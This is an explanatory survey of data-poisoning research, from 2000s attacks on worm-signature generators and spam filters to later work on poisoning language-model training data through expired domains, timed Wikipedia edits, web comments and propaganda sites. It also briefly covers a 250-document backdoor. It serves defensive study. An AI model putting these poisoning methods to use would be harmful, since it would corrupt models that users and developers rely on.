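# What 2000s research on poisoning intrusion detectors taught later work on poisoning large models

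## How detectors and language models learn from untrusted data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who controls some of that data can change what the system learns, and so what it later does, without breaking into the computer that runs it. Security researchers worked out much of this between about 2005 and 2010, using programs that learned to recognise computer worms, network intrusions and spam. Since about 2021, researchers have studied the same threat to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from web text, example answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. Language models are very different from the older programs, and whether a finding about those programs also holds for language models depends largely on how each takes in its data.

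### Why defenders turned to learning

An intrusion detection system compares the traffic entering a network with signatures, which are byte patterns found in known attacks. In the early 2000s, experts wrote these signatures by hand from recordings of a new attack, typically hours or days after its release, according to *Polygraph* by Newsome, Karp and Song.

Some worms spread too fast for people to block them in time. A worm is a program that exploits a software flaw to copy itself from machine to machine without help from a user. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). Slammer was easy to block because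 it was simple to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few important services needed. Many sites were filtering it within the hour, but by then it had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defence had to become automatic.

The other reason was that traffic changes. Web sites add pages, users take up new programs, and spammers reword their messages, so any fixed description of good and bad traffic goes out of date. Advocates of machine learning hoped for systems that would respond to evolving inputs, both hostile and benign, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) put it. But if a system adapts to hostile inputs, attackers can use those inputs to alter it.

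### Polygraph, step by step

A signature generator extracts byte patterns from captured attack traffic so that a network can block later copies of the attack. The first ones looked for a single long string common to all copies of a worm. A polymorphic worm defeats them by re-encoding itself at every infection, so its copies share hardly any long strings. Newsome and colleagues built Polygraph on the observation that some short strings must still stay the same, because a worm exploiting a particular flaw has to send certain protocol keywords and often a particular memory address for the victim's program to jump to. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found such fixed content in nearly all of them.

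Polygraph first uses a classifier to reassemble packets into flows (a flow is the stream of bytes in one connection) and divide the flows into two training sets. The suspicious pool holds traffic presumed hostile, and the innocuous pool holds traffic presumed normal. The classifier might collect whatever arrives at a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate visitors, or it might watch a server closely for signs of a break-in. Such methods are too inaccurate or too slow to block attacks one by one, but they are good enough to supply training data. Newsome and colleagues assumed that the classifier would make mistakes and that some legitimate flows, which they called noise, would land in the suspicious pool.

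Polygraph then extracts tokens, which it defines as contiguous byte strings. It finds every distinct string of at least two bytes that occurs in enough suspicious flows (at least three in the experiments). It ignores a string that occurs only inside a longer one, so "TTP" does not count if it appears only as part of "HTTP".

Polygraph builds a signature from the tokens. The simplest type, the conjunction signature, consists of all the tokens that appear in every suspicious sample. It matches a new flow if and only if the flow contains all of them, in any order. For a worm that exploited a flaw in the Apache web server, the signature contained ordinary pieces of a web request, including "GET" and two "Host" headers, and two bytes of the memory address. None of these would be enough alone. The longest string common to all copies was the protocol name "HTTP/1.1" with its line ending, and a filter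 using only this string would have blocked 92.5% of legitimate requests. The full conjunction wrongly matched 0.0024% of them, or about three flows in a ten-day recording of 125,301, and missed no copies of the worm.

Such wrong matches, in which a detector flags legitimate activity, are false positives. A false negative is an attack that the detector misses. A conjunction signature can miss later copies of a worm because it matches only those that contain every one of its tokens. When Polygraph learned from only two samples, it included strings that the two shared by chance, and the resulting signature missed every other copy. Three samples were enough to prevent this, as long as the shared strings really were coincidental.

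Requiring a token to appear in every sample also fails when the pool contains noise or a second worm. Polygraph therefore groups the suspicious flows first. It starts with one group per flow and repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature would match innocuous traffic least often, stopping when any further merger would cause too many false positives. It then generates a signature for each remaining group that has enough samples.

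A Bayes signature can match a flow that contains only some of its tokens. If a token occurs in a fraction *t* of the suspicious pool and a fraction *s* of innocuous traffic, its score depends on log(*t*/*s*), so a token that is common in worms and rare elsewhere scores high. Polygraph adds up the scores of the tokens present in a flow and blocks the flow if the total exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that catches the most flows in the suspicious pool while keeping false positives in the innocuous traffic below a fixed limit.

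In the Apache example, the threshold was 1.9934. The two address bytes scored 3.1517, "HTTP/1.1" scored 0.1108, "GET" scored 0.0035, and the rest scored almost nothing. The address bytes alone were enough to put a flow over the threshold, while all the other tokens together fell far short. This made the Bayes signature no more precise than the best single string, with a false positive rate of 0.008%. Its advantages are that it still matches a worm that drops one minor token and that it needs no grouping. Newsome and colleagues mixed five worm flows with growing amounts of legitimate traffic, and the Bayes signature kept catching the worm until noise exceeded 80% of the suspicious pool, after which it missed every copy. The noise in that test was ordinary traffic drawn at random, not traffic composed to mislead the learner.

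Spam filters have much the same structure. *Paragraph*, a later paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, described both with one model. In it, a first classifier that is too resource-intensive or too unreliable for everyday use labels some samples, and a learner uses them to build a classifier that needs fewer resources and handles everything else. For spam, the first classifier is usually the person reading the mail. SpamBayes, a popular filter of the period, gave each word a score based on how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumed that an organisation would retrain SpamBayes about once a week, and its main experiments used training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

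### Anomaly detectors and retraining

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so in principle it needs no samples of attacks. *Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, describes a very simple detector of this kind. During training it stores every distinct string of, say, five bytes that passes through a site's network. It then scores each new packet by the share of its strings that it has not stored. A few days of training traffic brought false alarms down to a low level. But because the detector records only whether a string has occurred, not how often, a single attack packet in the training traffic can make that attack's strings count as normal. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too sensitive to noisy training data and that cleaning large amounts of traffic by hand was infeasible. They instead used automatic sanitization,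 which removes suspected poison from data before training, and relied on strings from known attacks to decide what to drop.

Training a detector once is not enough either. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues tested a detector on traffic collected from the same web server months apart. A model that never changed raised alerts on about 7% of the new traffic, while the rate for one that kept updating fell back below 1%. Their updating system combined 25 small models covering roughly the last 75 hours, and each new model replaced the oldest. The stretch of past data that a regularly retrained model still learns from is called its training window. Other detectors updated in longer steps. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a traffic-volume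 detector that was trained on one week's traffic and used in the next. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledged that their own system could not tell a legitimate change from a long attack that slowly pollutes most of the small models.

### How a large language model takes in outside data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Outside data enters it at three main stages. Two recent projects that publish their methods in detail show the scale of each stage: Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of models.

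During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text usually comes from web crawls, books and articles (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). LLM-jp-4 used about 12 trillion over its whole training, and one of its sources was FineWeb, a collection of 24.5 billion web documents (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

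Nobody can read that much, so developers filter by machine. Liu and colleagues used an existing language model to grade 450,000 documents for educational value, trained a much smaller classifier on the grades, and ran it on all 24.5 billion documents in about a day and a half. *Paragraph* describes the same arrangement for worms and spam, in which a slow method labels a sample so that a faster one can handle the rest. The grade depends only on a page's text, not on who put the page there or why.

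The second stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, and instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests by training it on thousands to millions of example requests with good answers. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many more. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, included synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning.

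The third stage uses preference data, human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that reward models are usually trained on thousands of ranked comparisons. It adds that preferences can also come from other AI systems, or from signals such as Reddit upvotes, in which case anyone with an account can slightly influence what the model learns to prefer. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Both Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 use this method.

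The training stages are not cleanly separated. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the pipelines as increasingly elaborate, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction examples into a "midtraining" phase that follows the main pretraining run.

### The weakness they share

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by controlling some of its training data. It is possible in all these systems because the learner cannot tell who wrote an example or why. Polygraph receives only byte strings and a label, and a language model receives only text. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues pointed out that most learning algorithms assume training data comes from an indifferent source, such as nature, or even from a helpful teacher, whereas a worm's author is a "malicious teacher". In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) raised the same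 problem with anomaly detectors, since learning what is normal from observed traffic invites attackers to supply some of that traffic.

Researchers distinguish attacks by their aim. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make a model useless, or so error-prone that its owner switches it off. Nelson and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that makes a filter block legitimate mail, even a single expected message. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause a chosen error on chosen inputs while the model handles other inputs normally. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, so tests without the trigger will not reveal it.

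An attacker also has to keep the poison from being noticed. *Paragraph* describes red herring attacks, in which a worm's author adds strings that the worm does not need. These strings are spurious features, which the attacker plants in training examples and which have no real connection with the class being learned. The samples are real worms and are labelled as worms, so checking labels does not expose them. Such samples are correctly labelled poison, which later writers call "clean-label". Gradual poisoning instead spreads the bad examples over several rounds of retraining, so that each step looks normal.

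The poison fraction is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples. Either measure describes an attack on a spam filter with 10,000 training messages well enough, since a hundred poisoned messages are 1% of the total. A hundred poisoned pages in FineWeb would be about four in a billion. If an attack's success depends on the fraction, the size of web corpora strongly protects them, but if it depends on the count, size protects them very little.

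### Where the comparison strains

Polygraph classifies each network flow as a worm or not, and its owner can count the false positives and false negatives. A language model handles questions on any topic, so an error that an attacker plants on one topic may never show up in an average over general tests. The owner of a poisoned model may therefore have a harder time noticing the attack than the owner of a poisoned filter.

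Polygraph and language models also get their labels differently. To corrupt Polygraph, an attacker has to get a sample past the first classifier and into the right pool. Pretraining has no such pools. The label for each stretch of text is the word that follows it, so whoever writes a page also writes its labels. In this respect pretraining is closer to an anomaly detector like Anagram, which treats whatever appears in its training data as normal.

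Detectors and language models also differ in how often they are retrained. A spam filter that learns from fresh mail every week gives an attacker a new chance to poison it each time, and its owner a new chance to recover. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, and few developers will repeat such a run because of a handful of suspect pages. About 47 of those days went on pretraining and the phases attached to it. Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning took about nine days together, and the team ran each of them several times with different settings. These later stages are much closer than pretraining to the detectors of the 2000s in the size of their datasets and the ease of starting again.

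## How outsiders get data into a training set

Researchers who poisoned detectors in the 2000s rarely had to prove that an attacker could reach the training data. A honeypot records whatever strangers send it, including fake attacks, and a spam filter learns from the emails spammers send. An attacker targeting a web corpus, however, does not know which pages a developer will collect, when they will be collected, or which will be discarded. Researchers therefore had to show that outsiders could get text or images into a large model's training data, and much of the evidence dates from 2023 or later.

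### Old traffic as a defence

Polygraph's suspicious pool was open to attackers by design, but its designers had some control over the innocuous pool. They worried that someone writing a new worm would predict the signature Polygraph would generate, then send harmless traffic that matched it. If that traffic reached the innocuous pool, the correct signature would seem to cause many false positives, and Polygraph might discard it. To prevent this, they suggested filling the innocuous pool from an old recording of traffic, perhaps a month old. An attacker who discovers a software flaw today cannot put its byte patterns into last month's traffic. They can plant the patterns now and wait for the recording to age, but the delay gives the owners of vulnerable machines time to install a patch.

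In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues explained why relying on an old recording of traffic fails against a patient attacker. If the attacker finds the flaw before the software's makers do, nobody can say how old the recording should be. The larger weakness is that useful poison need not be related to the flaw. An attacker with no exploit can choose arbitrary byte strings, send harmless traffic containing all of them, and wait for the recording to age. Once an exploit is available, the attacker includes a few of the strings in each copy of the worm.

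The Bayes learner then finds the strings more often in worms than in normal traffic and counts them as signs of a worm. But each planted flow contains all the strings and each worm copy only some, so the planted flows can score higher than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then also flags the planted flows. If there are enough of them to exceed Polygraph's limit on false positives, Polygraph raises the threshold and misses every copy of the worm, because it cannot distinguish the attacker's planted flows from legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues supported this with a calculation, not a trial on a working network. They added that strings absent from ordinary traffic may suit the attacker best, because the attacker can then estimate how common the strings are in the pool.

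An old recording therefore keeps out only poison that depends on something the attacker did not yet know when the recording was made. It may also lack content that has since become common in legitimate traffic.

### Expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could modify a large model's training set, which most earlier work had not done. Hundreds of papers had assumed that the attacker already could, and had studied what would follow. Carlini and colleagues looked at how people distribute very large datasets and found two gaps in timing.

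An outsider can poison some image datasets by taking over expired domain names. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image collections publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images themselves. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register it and serve different images to all later downloaders. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different data.

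"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports what share of the images in ten datasets an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains, based on lookups of every domain in May and August 2022.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
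| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

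Older datasets have had more time for their domains to expire, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it. For LAION-400M, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether people still downloaded the datasets, since these shares would matter little otherwise. They bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every request, and counted visitors who requested nearly all of the listed images on those domains. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

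They also tested, on their own machines, whether an attacker could poison a model by changing only the images and leaving the captions alone. They trained a model that matches images to captions on LAION-400M, after replacing 1,000 images for each of twenty targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset per target. For ten targets, they tried to make the model assign a particular picture to a wrong category, and succeeded with six. For the other ten, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded with nine. Twenty targets in a single training run is a small sample, but the result shows that an attacker can succeed without writing the captions.

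To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The one suspicious case in CC-3M turned out to be a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in the LAION-400M domains they sampled.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead publishes complete copies, or snapshots, at regular intervals. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. But an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, where it stays permanently even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning.

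A malicious edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot only if the article is copied before the edit is reverted, so an attacker has to predict when the copying program will reach that article. Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the timing of one snapshot was a good guide to the next. The predictions were usually correct to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues could determine the true copying times only to within another half hour or so, and therefore assumed that an attacker could predict them to within an hour. Roughly 32% of the reversions in their data took longer than an hour.

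They combined the two distributions and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and expected limits on editing speed and account bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker targeting a particular subject would need only a few articles. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers of models for those languages also often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

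### Hashes, random order and delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders would discard every image whose code no longer matched. This stops the attack completely but also discards images that site owners have merely resized or recompressed. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can construct replacement images that still match.

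Maintainers of six of the datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added hashes. The LAION-400M hashes were optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the first version of their paper. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but almost none of the download programs checked them.

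They suggested two changes for Wikipedia. The first was to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not time an edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit made at an arbitrary time, provided the attacker did not keep restoring it from new accounts. The second change was to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Lengthening the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

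Delayed inclusion and Polygraph's old trace both put time between the writing of the data and its use, but they protect the learner in different ways. Nobody inspects Polygraph's trace while it ages, so the delay helps only if the attacker does not yet know what to plant. People read Wikipedia's articles during the delay, so it works even against an attacker who planned everything in advance, as long as an editor recognises the edit as bad. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that it would fail for little-read articles, languages with few moderators, and changes that look valid to a human reader. That last failure is close to the one in *Paragraph*, where the planted traffic was also harmless.

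Simply letting data age would achieve even less for ordinary web text than it did for Polygraph, because a worm's author had to wait for an exploit, while someone who wants future models to favour a company or a government knows that goal from the start.

### Comments on ordinary pages

Most pretraining text comes from sources other than image lists and Wikipedia. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the pretraining data of Olmo 3. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3 itself. Carlini and colleagues had no good defence for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to catch bad changes. They suggested trusting only content that appears on many separate sites, but left the details to others.

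In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders could get text into pretraining data by commenting on other people's web pages, which requires no purchase or precise timing. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Dolma 3's filters then kept 5.5% of the pages concerned. The product is about 0.13%.

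The probability per page is small, but the web is large, and 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a training set, which they considered feasible with automated posting. However, they posted nothing on live sites, and many sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not reveal. The same method showed that advertisements don't work, because their content never reaches the extracted text.

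Poisoned data that gets into a training set may also have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of test cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, a planted opinion would be less likely to survive in a full-sized chatbot, although even the largest model tested was very small by current standards.

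As defences, they proposed filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to flag new comments. Most new comments are honest, so snapshot comparison can only help a developer decide which text to check more closely.

Outsiders also supply data for the later training stages. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but that researchers have done much less work on how practical this would be.

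### Propaganda published in bulk

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

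The sites' purpose is partly inferred. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls it almost certain that the network is meant to shape language models' answers. The technology news site The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom NewsGuard links to Russian disinformation, as telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. His remark shows that the idea of influencing AI training was being discussed, but not who planned the Pravda sites or why.

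It is hard to tell whether planting false stories online poisons a chatbot, because a chatbot can repeat a false story for two reasons. The story may have been in its training data, or the chatbot may have found it through a live web search. Only the first case is poisoning, and a developer can deal with the second by blocking the site.

According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of cases. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to training, but the test could not establish that because several of the chatbots also search the web.

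A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, and none came in answers about well-known false claims. The researchers concluded that the cause was a shortage of good sources, which they call a data void, rather than manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, since a manipulator can exploit a void by publishing on subjects that nobody else covers. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study was small and in English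 only.

Larger studies of live search have found that AI assistants cite ordinary state media more than covert networks. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

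There is less evidence about training itself. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test what a model had learned, the researchers gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They could not test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. That cutoff protected the model from those later articles, much as training on an old traffic trace would protect an intrusion detector from newly injected data.

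Other material gave mixed results. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, were mostly empty in the archive because their text loads only when a browser runs a script.

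DFRLab concluded that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result shows that propaganda gets into the data, but a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence does not necessarily treat the article as true or repeat its claims to users. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, in which a backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Changing what a model says about a subject that many other training documents cover is a different task, and Graf and colleagues' experiment is the closer comparison.

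The balance of sources probably matters most in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Governments can have that much influence on a corpus without a hidden campaign.

### What developers check

Some developers now select training data partly by its origin. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model for European languages whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier model that had been filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way. Larger companies have been less specific. When the think tank Demos reported that about one in six of 3,000 chatbot answers supported claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, OpenAI replied that it filters harmful content and works to detect covert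 influence campaigns, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). OpenAI did not explain in that reply how it checks the origin of its training data.

Lists of banned sites can also miss propaganda because the same narratives appear on mainstream sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether each supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did.

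## Disabling a model or causing a chosen error

An attacker who can add data to a training set may want to ruin the whole model or cause one particular error. Many attacks on detectors fell between these two goals, as do some of the best-known attacks on language models.

### A taxonomy of attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. One axis, influence, separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. A causative attack changes what the system learns through its training data, so all poisoning is causative. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained system already gets wrong, for example by sending probes and seeing which get through.

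Another axis is the kind of harm. In an integrity attack, an intrusion passes as normal, which is a false negative. In an availability attack, the system produces so many false negatives and false positives that it becomes effectively unusable. The remaining axis, specificity, is a continuous scale, from an attacker who cares about a single input or a small set of inputs to one who accepts any error in a broad class. For poisoning, harm and specificity combine as follows.

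| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Let a specific intrusion through | Make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | Let at least one intrusion through | Make the system unusable for everyone |

An availability attack can therefore also be targeted, as when it blocks one person's mail. The usual contrast between availability and targeted attacks compares opposite corners of the table, where one attack disables the whole system and the other lets one chosen intrusion through.

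Later work defined the boundary between integrity and availability slightly differently. Nelson and colleagues, an overlapping group at Berkeley, defined it by type of error, counting false negatives as integrity violations and false positives as availability violations. Barreno and colleagues illustrated their 2010 revision of the taxonomy with attacks on the SpamBayes filter.

### Two attacks on SpamBayes

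Nelson and colleagues tested a broad and a narrow availability attack on SpamBayes. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always learned the attacker's messages as spam, which was the correct label.

SpamBayes calculates a raw score for each word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Raw scores range from 0 for words found only in legitimate mail to 1 for words found only in spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message into a single score between 0 and 1. It labels the message spam if this score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" in between.

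In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain an entire vocabulary. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary messages as spam, the word appears in about 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and its raw score is 0.66. The same happens to much of the vocabulary of ordinary mail, because most words occur in only a small share of messages.

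Nelson and colleagues tried two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 others, a poison fraction of 1%, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter.

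The figure of 1% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have supplied about three-quarters of the tokens in the training set. Researchers who poison language models often measure poison as a share of tokens, so those percentages are not comparable with this one.

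The focused attack needs much less text because the attacker wants to block only one expected message. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that names rival companies, their products and their employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and then blocks the rivals' bids.

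To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained the filter on inboxes of 5,000 messages. When they added 300 attack messages containing 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words, it misclassified 32%. Partial guesses worked because the attack raised the scores of the guessed words considerably and lowered the scores of the others slightly. Other mail still arrives normally, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

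### Allergy attacks

A signature generator can do similar damage to a whole network because it is meant to block traffic without human approval. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could make such a system block legitimate requests, which they called an allergy attack.

They tested it on Autograph, a signature generator that treats a machine as suspicious if it appears to be scanning the network for targets. Autograph then extracts signatures from whatever the suspicious machines send, without checking whether the extracted bytes play any part in an attack. A machine that behaves like a scanner can therefore send pieces of an ordinary web request, and Autograph may turn them into a signature that blocks legitimate requests.

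Chung and Mok targeted three pages on their own department's website. Autograph keeps a list of content that it must not turn into signatures, and they put the target requests on that list to make the attack harder. They made ten attempts for each combination of settings. Wherever the pieces of the request were long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight of the ten attempts produced a signature. Many of these signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser. The researchers fed recorded attack traffic to Autograph offline, so the test left out the other suspicious traffic that a working system would have seen. They thought an attacker could overcome that extra traffic by using more machines.

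One remedy, used by Polygraph, is to test each new signature on a recording of normal traffic and reject it if it matches too much of it. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) describes two ways around this check. One is to target requests that do not exist yet, such as those for next month's pages on a news site that puts dates in its addresses. No recording contains these requests, so the signature appears to cause no false positives. Polygraph's designers suggested using old recordings, which are especially weak against this attack.

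The attacker can also make the generator produce many signatures that each block little enough traffic to pass the check but together can block a great deal. Chung and Mok experimented with Polygraph and a similar generator, Hamsa, and concluded that the two methods would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

### How availability attacks help attackers evade detection

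The dictionary attack only marginally changed how SpamBayes classified spam. It still helps a spammer, because a victim who keeps losing legitimate mail will either search the spam folder regularly or switch the filter off, and will see the spam in both cases. Barreno and colleagues described the same tactic against intrusion detectors, in which an attacker causes so many errors that an administrator disables the system.

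The tactic works because customers complain when a network blocks their requests, while a missed intrusion may go unnoticed for months. Operators therefore have a strong reason to act on false positives, even when doing so leaves the network open to attack. Human review may not solve the problem. Chung and Mok considered having administrators approve each signature, but said that in practice administrators turn off a signature generator that requires this.

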